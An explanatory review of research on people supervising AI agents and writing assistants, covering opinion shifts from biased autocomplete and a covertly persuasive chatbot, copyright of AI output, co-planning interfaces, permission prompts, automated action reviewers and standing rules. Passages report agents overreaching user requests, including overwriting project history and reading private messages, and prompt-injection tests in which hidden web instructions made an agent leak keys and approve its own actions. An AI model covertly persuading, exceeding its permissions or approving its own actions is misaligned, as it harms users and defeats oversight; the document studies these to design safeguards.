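More recent experiments found similar shifts on weightier questions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Both what people wrote and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position, and most people were unaware of it. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study when it appeared in a journal in March 2026.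 Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed opinions more than giving people the arguments to read did. Taking part in the writing may therefore make people easier to influence, because they come to believe what they helped write.

These experiments measured opinions after a writing task on one assigned topic. Ordinary use over a longer period seems to shift opinions much less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage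 point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, among people who had previously used an ordinary chatbot.

The two sets of results are compatible. The covert chatbot could act only when its subject came up, which may have happened rarely, and its users were not composing a statement of their own views. The writing assistants made suggestions on the disputed question while people were deciding what to say about it. The eight-week trial is the better guide for someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails, and its results are reassuring. They are less reassuring for a columnist or a student who drafts arguments with an assistant every week, because the trial did not assign anyone to work that way.

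### Copyright as a test of control

US copyright law uses a different test of authorship, based on what the person contributed to the finished work rather than how she feels about it. The law protects the particular way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. The US Copyright Office applied this principle to generative AI in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to make her the author of the output. It reasoned that prompts are instructions that convey ideas, and that the system determines how to express them.

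One of the report's examples was a prompt for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The generator chose the cat's breed and pose, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. In the Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times does not make the user the author, because she is still choosing among results she did not control. In 2023 the Office refused to register a prize-winning image by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts, after he declined to exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

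A person can still own what she adds. The Office accepts claims to human work that remains visible in the output, such as a drawing the person supplied, and to creative editing or arrangement of generated material. On this basis it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, head of the image-software company Invoke, made it by generating an image and then regenerating selected regions about 35 times. The registration covers how he selected, coordinated and arranged the generated material, but not the individual pieces. Keirsey made far fewer requests than Allen, but he decided which part of the picture each one would change.

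The courts have settled only the case of a work with no human author. In March 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026.

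Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, the baker could probably claim copyright only in the wording she wrote herself and any creative changes she made to the rest. Her six points are ideas and facts, which copyright doesn't protect. She decided what the letter says and must answer for it, but she may not legally be the author of most of its sentences. If she had written all 400 words herself, she would own the copyright even if the letter was dull and the figure for her lost trade was wrong.

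## Planning and working alongside an agent

The baker could read her letter before she signed it, but if an agent places an order for her, a mistake may already have cost money by the time she sees the result. Some designers therefore let the person share the work as it happens. In co-planning, the person and the agent write and edit a plan together before or during its execution. The person can also take over a step, change the plan partway through and hand the work back.

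### One order from plan to payment

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research system from Microsoft that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Suppose the baker asks it to order paper bags. A coordinating program called the Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear, and asks her how many bags she needs and what size. It then drafts a plan in plain language and assigns each step to a specialised agent:

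1. Browsing agent: find suppliers of medium paper bags.
2. Coding agent: put the prices for 1,000 bags in a table.
3. Browsing agent: order from the cheapest supplier.

The baker knows that butter soaks through cheap bags, so she changes the first step to specify greaseproof ones. She also adds a step in which the agent asks her to choose the supplier. She can edit the list directly or type her changes as a message, and the agent does nothing until she accepts the plan. Correcting a misunderstanding at this point is much easier than after the agent has worked for an hour.

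While the agents work, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is finished, whether the plan still makes sense, and which agent should act next. If the supplier has sold out, it drafts a new plan for the baker to approve. She can watch the browser, pause the work at any time, or take control immediately by clicking in the browser herself. She might choose a later delivery date, tell the agent what she changed, and let it continue.

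The agents can also hand work to her. The Orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and has a written description of what she can do, such as answering questions or solving CAPTCHAs. The description tells the Orchestrator to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile, so they arrived at this wording by trying out the system. Magentic-UI therefore relies on a language model's interpretation of a short paragraph rather than an explicit threshold like LookOut's.

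A separate check covers actions that she cannot undo. The developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs her approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might need it, so another language model judges each click. Once the bags are ordered, she can review what the agents did, ask follow-up questions, and save the plan for the next order.

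### Simulated helpers and real users

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires skills such as browsing, reading files and running code. One simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents. Another ran on the same model as the agents, GPT-4o, but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

| Who helped | Correct answers | Tasks where the system asked for help |
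|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with a written solution plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The second simulated user raised the score by nearly 22 points while apparently giving very little help. But it also supplied the final answer whenever the system failed to give one, which happened in 18% of tasks. Much of the gain could therefore have come from those answers.

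Mozannar and colleagues call these results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in at any time. That is true only if real people know as much and pay as much attention as the simulated user, and the baker has no written solution for choosing a supplier. The best autonomous agents already scored about 80% on GAIA's test questions by July 2025, so switching to a better agent would probably have helped more than either simulated user.

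In the study with real people, 12 participants used Magentic-UI for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting a website's tuna appetizers in a spreadsheet, and calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Many edited the plans to add their preferences, and several found that the agents followed the plans faithfully. The agents responded less reliably to changes made during the work, and one participant complained that the system "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

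Participants often took over because the agent was slow or wrong, which a better model could fix. They also took over to explore something that interested them or to keep control of sensitive information, and those reasons would remain. They gave the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, but only five of the 12 wanted to use it frequently.

Being able to intervene did not always make people careful. One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as "probably good enough". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the same sessions, reports that ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question ended in a wrong answer. Neither paper measured whether Magentic-UI saved people time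 compared with doing the tasks themselves.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the normal settings. With the protections switched off, hidden instructions made the agent leak private keys and log in to its own interface to approve its own actions. These tests showed that the system would ask before taking risky actions, but they did not show that a busy user would refuse those actions. Magentic-UI therefore also runs its agents in isolated software containers, which limit the damage if the user approves an action she shouldn't.

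### Deciding in advance who does what

Magentic-UI involves the person mainly when its agents get stuck. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people choose beforehand which steps to do themselves. It works inside a document editor for scientific researchers and is modelled on computational notebooks, in which programmers run code one block at a time and see each result before continuing.

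A food scientist might highlight the question "What slows staling in sourdough?" in her notes. Cocoa suggests several plans, and the one she picks becomes an editable list in the document. She uses a switch on each step to assign it to herself or to the agent. For example, she might have the agent list relevant topics, then pick a few important papers herself and have the agent search for similar ones. The agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to her.

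A Cocoa user can run the whole plan or go one step at a time, correcting each result before the next step uses it. If the agent returns twelve papers and three are off topic, she can delete those three. If she changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. Some users wanted to keep the replaced steps because their results were still useful.

Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects, once with Cocoa and once with a chat window connected to the same agent. Participants gave Cocoa a median rating of 4 out of 5 for how easily they could steer it, and gave chat a 3. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session looking over results and 15% improving those results or doing steps themselves. With chat, they spent 54% and 3% of the session on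 these activities.

Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed with Cocoa. Most participants assigned every step to the agent, including steps Cocoa had initially assigned to them. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said there was too little time in the session to do steps by hand.

Seven of the 16 then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more of the work for themselves, including reading papers closely, developing arguments and working out what was new about a project. This fits what nine doctoral students had told Feng and colleagues before the team built Cocoa. The students wanted to do the higher-level reasoning themselves, partly because it gave them ideas, and one worried about "feeling enough ownership" if AI made the important decisions.

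The lab study can't show which feature made Cocoa easier to steer, because the chat version lacked the editable plan, the step-by-step execution and the editable results. The week-long study had no comparison group. Cocoa gave people more control, but both studies relied on the participating researchers' own opinions of the results, so there is no clear evidence that it improved their research.

### Plans that look right

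People can edit an agent's plan and still miss its flaws. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied trust and performance when people used agents as daily assistants and could edit plans and supervise individual steps. Feng and colleagues summarise the experiment as showing that involvement during execution could significantly improve performance but took a lot of mental effort. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it as evidence that involvement in planning does not lead to appropriate trust, which means relying on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong.

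One likely reason is that a plan shows what the agent intends to do but few of the facts that could make the plan fail. "Find prices, compare them, order the cheapest" looks like a sensible plan for buying bags, even if one supplier's prices leave out delivery. The baker can discover the problem only when the prices arrive, unless she already knows that supplier. Editing the plan may even make her more confident in it, because it now includes her own ideas. The lack of facts in a plan would also explain why involvement helped during execution, when there were results to check.

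A short plan also leaves many decisions open. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan had two steps, and agents often did more within a step than its description suggested. Mozannar and colleagues hoped that co-planning would let people watch the agent less closely afterwards. But if agreeing on a plan makes people trust a bad one, they still need to watch the agent closely after they agree.

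More powerful tools for editing plans might help people find such faults. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, tested this with AMBIPOM, which displays a plan as a diagram where boxes represent steps and arrows show which steps use the results of others. Thirteen people from one industrial research lab each answered eight questions, such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Each question came with a draft plan, possibly containing errors, that participants had to correct and run.

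For four of the questions, participants used a simpler version that let them comment on the whole plan or change boxes and arrows by hand. For the other four, they could also comment on a selected part, and merge or split steps by hand or with the model's help.

| Average result | Simpler controls | Full controls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan quality (0–3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
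| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing the diagram (1–7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Number of editing actions | 30 | 45 |

The versions differed by only four correct answers out of 52 tasks each, and He and colleagues did not test whether the difference was significant. The extra controls may not have done any harm. They made editing feel easier, but there is no sign that they improved the answers or saved time.

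The main difficulty may have been checking edits rather than making them. Participants came to trust the model's help with merging and splitting more as they used it, but as they got tired, they checked less and accepted plausible results that they would have inspected earlier in the session. He and colleagues concluded that planning tools should give more help with checking edits and fitting them into the rest of the plan.

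In a separate test without human participants, He and colleagues damaged correct plans and had a model repair them according to written instructions. The results show why fitting edits together is hard. On maths problems, the repaired plans led to the right answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 55% when it saw and rewrote just the selected part. Partial rewriting worked well for changing a step's description (90%) but very badly for adding a step (13%).

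Replacing only the selected part, as DirectGPT does, works less well for plans because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If the baker adds a step that converts prices per box into prices per bag, but the comparison step still uses the old prices, the plan picks the wrong supplier even though each step looks correct by itself. When the model was given the whole plan but still rewrote only part of it, its success rate rose to 66%.

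### Working at the same time

With Magentic-UI and Cocoa, the person and the agent mostly take turns on a given step. Son and colleagues studied what happens when both work on the same design at once. Their first agent took spoken requests in Figma, a design program, and built each element in view of the user. Ten professional designers tried it and often wanted to step in.

The agent compared the design before and after each round of work but did not record who had made each change, so it sometimes misread or reversed the designers' edits. Designers who experienced this avoided further edits while the agent was working. Others never tried editing during its work because they expected an interruption to disrupt the agent, as had happened with other systems.

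Son and colleagues then built CLEO, which tracks who did what by comparing the canvas with what its own commands should have produced and attributing any differences to the designer. Its instructions forbid it to undo her changes unless she asks. It keeps its plan unless her actions clearly conflict with the plan's overall direction.

Even if the agent can identify who made an edit, the edit's meaning may be unclear. Suppose CLEO is making cards for the bakery's page, first for sourdough, then rye, then brioche. After it finishes the sourdough card, with the price in black, but before it starts on rye, the designer copies the card, changes the name to "Rye" and makes the price green. Her edit could mean three things.

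| What she means | What the agent should do | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An example to copy: prices should be green | Make the other prices green | It changes cards she was happy with |
| A finished subtask: the rye card is done | Go straight to the brioche card | The page has no rye card, if hers was only an experiment |
| Separate work: she is trying something out | Leave her copy alone and make its own rye card | The page has two rye cards |

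Son and colleagues saw designers do all three. CLEO's instructions cover the second and third, but they conflict here. Under one, the agent should not redo what the user has already done, so it should skip the rye card. Under another, it should leave the user's copies alone and work only on the originals, so it should probably make its own rye card.

The position of the copy would help the agent decide. If the designer puts it in the empty space next to the sourdough card, it is probably the finished rye card, but if she puts it outside the page, it is probably an experiment. The green price is harder to interpret, because a single change could be an exception or the start of a pattern. By Horvitz's reasoning, the agent could carry on with the brioche photograph, which she needs anyway, and ask about the colour before it reaches the price. Four designers in the second study wanted a more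 direct way to signal the agent, by dragging its on-screen character towards an element that needed attention or away from their own work.

In that study, 12 professional designers used CLEO for two tasks. The researchers analysed 255 turns, each consisting of a request and the agent's work on it. In 33.73% of turns, designers worked alongside the agent by editing or reusing its unfinished output. They watched it for at least part of 70.2% of turns and left it alone for at least part of 69.4%. Designers used the chance to work concurrently, but the study does not show whether this gave better results, because it did not compare CLEO with an agent that made designers wait, and nobody rated the finished designs.

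The designers' reasons for stepping in suggest how much of this concurrent work would continue with better agents. They edited, redirected or stopped the agent in 15.3% of turns because its work was poor, and in 10.6% because it had misunderstood the task. Better agents would make both problems less common. But designers also stepped in because they wanted to see a result sooner (14.5%), refine details themselves (9.8%) or pursue an idea that the unfinished work had given them (4.3%). A faster agent would give them less reason to hurry it, but also less time to react to unfinished work. Son and colleagues note that if an agent completes the whole page almost instantly, the designer may end up reviewing finished pages instead.

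## Approval prompts and standing permission rules

Working beside an agent takes time and attention, which many people use an agent to save. A common compromise is to let the agent work alone but check its actions before they take effect. Designers do this in three main ways, and most products combine them.

Suppose the baker's agent is negotiating with a packaging supplier and is about to email her sales records to the supplier. With a permission prompt, the agent stops and asks her to allow or refuse that one email. With automated review, a second AI model compares the email with what she asked for, then blocks it or lets it through. With a standing rule, she has decided in advance that the agent may never send out sales records, so the software blocks the email without asking her.

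*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent products. Fifteen asked for approval while working, 14 let users write rules, and 16 let users limit which folders or services the agent could reach. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could hardly see or control. In the Claude chatbot, for example, the "Needs approval" setting sometimes let an AI model approve an action without telling the user.

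### A veto with no part in the work

A permission prompt gives the person only a veto. The agent proposes every step and decides when to interrupt, so it keeps nearly all the initiative. The baker can stop the email but can't improve it, and she sees it without the dozens of steps around it. If people approve such requests carelessly, that is evidence against relying on vetoes, but it is much weaker evidence about designs in which the person writes the plan or edits the work.

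Figures from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to support this distinction. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic suggests that many people click through prompts by reflex and look more carefully at plans.

The two figures measure different things, though. Approving 97% of prompts is correct if 97% of the actions are safe, and Anthropic accepts that most probably were. Rejecting a plan can simply mean asking for changes. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, gives the option as "No, keep planning", after which the user tells the agent what to change. Someone who only wants the work done in a different order would count as rejecting the plan. The 39% therefore shows that people often take part when they can read the plan and have an opinion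 about it, but not that they find its faults, which people often missed in the planning studies.

Programmers' own accounts are better evidence of carelessness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half believed they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a decline known as approval fatigue. One developer complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

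Even an attentive user may not understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Incident reports leave out every case in which a prompt prevented harm, so they can't show how often prompts work.

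### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To measure how well people use the veto, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run.

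The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts also give the overlap between the two:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Based on the table, requiring both auto mode and these testers to approve every command would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

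Refusals also fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but some of the fall may reflect who was still answering, since people who click quickly may get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the timing of the planted command. The refusal rate was already very low before anyone had much time to tire, so shorter sessions alone would not fix the problem.

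The 13.6% may not apply to everyone. The company was testing its own product just before making it the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer working on her own company's database might check commands more carefully, or she might be too absorbed in her work to check them at all. The experiment compared how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many safe ones each would have blocked by mistake.

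Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one person in seven reads every prompt, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. An employer could respond to the first by choosing reviewers carefully, but the second would call for fewer prompts. None of these problems is likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The automated check was much better at stopping blatant dangers than people doing a coding job with routine prompts.

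### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. The agent can read files and edit the project's own files without review, since version control lets the user inspect and undo those edits. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it considers the action again, reasoning at length. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't sway its decision.

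When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

With the second look, the reviewer wrongly blocks fewer actions but also misses more that it should block. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. Of 52 real cases the company collected in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick decision missed 6.6% and the full process 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rates could be quite different.

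In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. She could have confirmed this in a second if she was reading the approval prompt. This suggests using the reviewer to sort actions and asking the user only about the few where her consent is unclear.

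OpenAI built a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions taken inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can do. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way forward in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. In tests with invented cases of agents going too far, the reviewer refused 90.3%.

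A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since an automated reviewer also approves about 99% of requests. Neither company presents automated review as a guarantee. Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, though this is much weaker evidence than the experiment. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

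Users chose their own mode, and cautious users may have kept manual approval for work where mistakes are most serious. The flagging alone could also produce the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that six sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions. The rates among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. A fair comparison would assign users to a mode at random and measure the rate among all sessions.

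### Rules that are too broad, and rules that decide nothing

A standing rule should avoid relying on either a tired user or a fallible reviewer, because the user decides once, with time to think, and software then applies that decision every time. In practice, many people write rules mainly to get rid of prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a common programming language, which lets the agent do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on.

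Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, while nothing narrows it again. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

People who don't write software might make more careful rules if the choices were in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as reading the user's private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

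One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to them. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
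|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment for the order and type of action, the group with its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The difference from the automated-review group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't clearly save time, because the rules took time to write. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

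The rules protected people poorly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. The rules blocked 31 overreach actions, allowed 15 automatically, and triggered prompts for 199. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for 90% of the overreach that went ahead in this group.

It is harder to explain why these participants approved so much more than people who saw the same descriptions without writing rules. This was partly because those who most disliked an action had often chosen "never", so they didn't see the later prompt. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if we count every action the rules handled automatically as a refusal, people in this group approved 54% of all overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that the limits were already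 in place, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

Yan had also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, to balance the numbers. These later recruits did not create the gap, because it was 25 points among the participants assigned at random. However, only 16 of those randomly assigned participants had written rules.

Choosing "ask" for deletion was reasonable, because "never" would have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, as the task required. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful. They could not have known that when they wrote the rule. Standing rules generally have this problem because users have to decide before they have seen the cases.

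How a system handles a flagged action can matter as much as how well it detects one. In the group with automated review, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the user, but participants approved 46.1% of them. Claude Code instead blocks a flagged action by default, and the agent normally has to find another approach.

### Why one group refused far more than the other

People who had to approve every action in Yan's study refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers refused less than 14% of the dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies probably account for most of this gap, which is otherwise surprising because a command that could destroy data seems easier to object to than $12 of travel insurance.

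Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study (39%) were overreach, whereas a tester answering 50 harmless prompts saw one dangerous command among them (about 2%). When nearly every request is safe, approving without reading is nearly always right, and people soon learn this. But people do not keep getting stricter as the share of bad actions rises. In Yan's automated-review group, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, yet people refused slightly less often than those who saw all 18 actions. The frequency of bad actions may mainly affect whether people read the prompts.

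Yan's participants could also tell what they were approving, because each prompt described the action in ordinary words, such as "Read your private messages". The testers, in contrast, had to recognise danger in the text of a command. Even with plain wording, participants approved some actions outside the task. In the group asked to approve every action, 88.2% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have wanted the call or the insurance, so approving them was not necessarily a mistake.

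Yan's participants had less time to become fatigued, as they made 18 decisions in about 11 minutes. However, the testers' refusal rate was only about 17% even early in their sessions, so session length explains only part of the gap.

Yan's participants were also more alert to the problem than the testers were. Before starting, they answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, five of which described the assistant doing something they had not asked for. They then only had to supervise, while the testers also had to write code.

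Another experiment helps separate the legibility of approval prompts from their frequency. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and the request does not show that the agent built the file from the full invoices.

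With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43.3% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The rate was 24.2% when the prompt used the same facts to state the consequence, for example that the file came from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the final drop from 32.5% to 24.2% was small enough to be chance.

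When half of the requests were unsafe, people with an uninformative prompt still refused 45% of the unsafe ones, about three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. When the prompt made the consequences clear, people refused about 76%. The people and tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that it matters a good deal both how common unsafe requests are and how easy the prompts are to understand. Everyday work with a coding agent is closer to the testers' situation, with rare dangers, obscure commands and many prompts.

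### Making a prompt worth reading

Clearer prompts take longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the one that stated the consequence. At 100 prompts a day, decisions would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and few people would keep that up. People also refused slightly more legitimate requests when they had more information. Detailed prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them. Automated review and sandboxes can reduce the number, so they are useful even to someone who wants the user to decide the important cases.

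Standing rules can remove more prompts if they decide a case without asking the user. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of programmers said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of their machine. These limits make good "never" rules because the user can decide on them without knowing the details of a future case. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, since whether it is acceptable depends on the file. A limit stated only in the conversation is less dependable than a rule. According to Anthropic, auto mode follows such limits but can lose one if the software shortens a long conversation, so users who want a firm guarantee need to set a rule.

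Systems could also learn rules from what people approve. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the program might propose a rule covering only that person for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tired user might confirm the rule as readily as she approved the messages, so it would be safer to propose it at the end of the job than in the middle of a run of prompts.

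Refusals are a better source of information, because people give them less often and usually for a reason, but a "deny" button records little of that reason. If the baker refuses to let her agent order from a certain supplier, she may object to the price, the supplier or ordering at all this week. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. The agent could then stop proposing variations of an approach she has ruled out.

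## Catching errors in work an agent has done

Permission prompts and rules can stop a dangerous action, but finished work can be faulty even when every action behind it was harmless. An agent building the bakery's order form has to edit files and run code, and no permission prompt will reveal that the form loses every order placed after 6 p.m. Someone has to find that defect in the finished form. Advocates of mixed initiative expect a person who took part in the work to be better at finding such defects than one who delegated it. Most of the theory behind that expectation comes from research on factories and aircraft.

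### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where a computer did the routine work and a human operator watched for trouble. She argued that operators could do this job well only if they were still running the process themselves.

Operators lose their skill when they stop practising, so someone who ran a plant by hand for years may be a beginner again after a long spell of watching it run automatically. She then has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. She also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time.

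After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Some employers made operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she can't check those decisions properly and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The baker is in the same position when she reviews code she couldn't have written.

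Psychologists call it the out-of-the-loop problem when people who have been watching a system are slow to understand and correct a failure. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In an early experiment on navigation with an expert system, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the system failed, most likely because they had been taking in information passively instead of working with it.

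Across 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation, more automation improved routine performance but left people less aware of what was going on and worse at taking over after a breakdown. These harms seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. This supports designs in which the program gathers and analyses information and leaves the decision to the person.

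However, these results may not carry over to agents. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. Those 18 experiments also measured failure by how well people took over after the automation had stopped working. When a defect is silent, nothing visibly stops, so the person first has to suspect that something is wrong. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason, but an agent can deliver a polished page with a broken order form.

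### Why taking part could help or hurt

Suppose a designer builds a bakery's order form with an agent. While they work on the opening hours, she may remember that the bakery takes orders in the evening for the next morning, so she knows to place a test order at seven in the evening. If she had delegated the whole job, she might have placed one order after lunch, seen it arrive and stopped testing.

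Taking part in the planning could also make a designer less suspicious of the agent's work. In the studies of Magentic-UI's action records by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. Another participant looked more closely when the agent took a different path from the one they would have taken. But if the designer has written the plan, the agent's path will nearly always resemble her own, so she loses that warning. This may partly explain why planning with an agent did not lead people to trust it appropriately in the experiment by Gaole He and colleagues.

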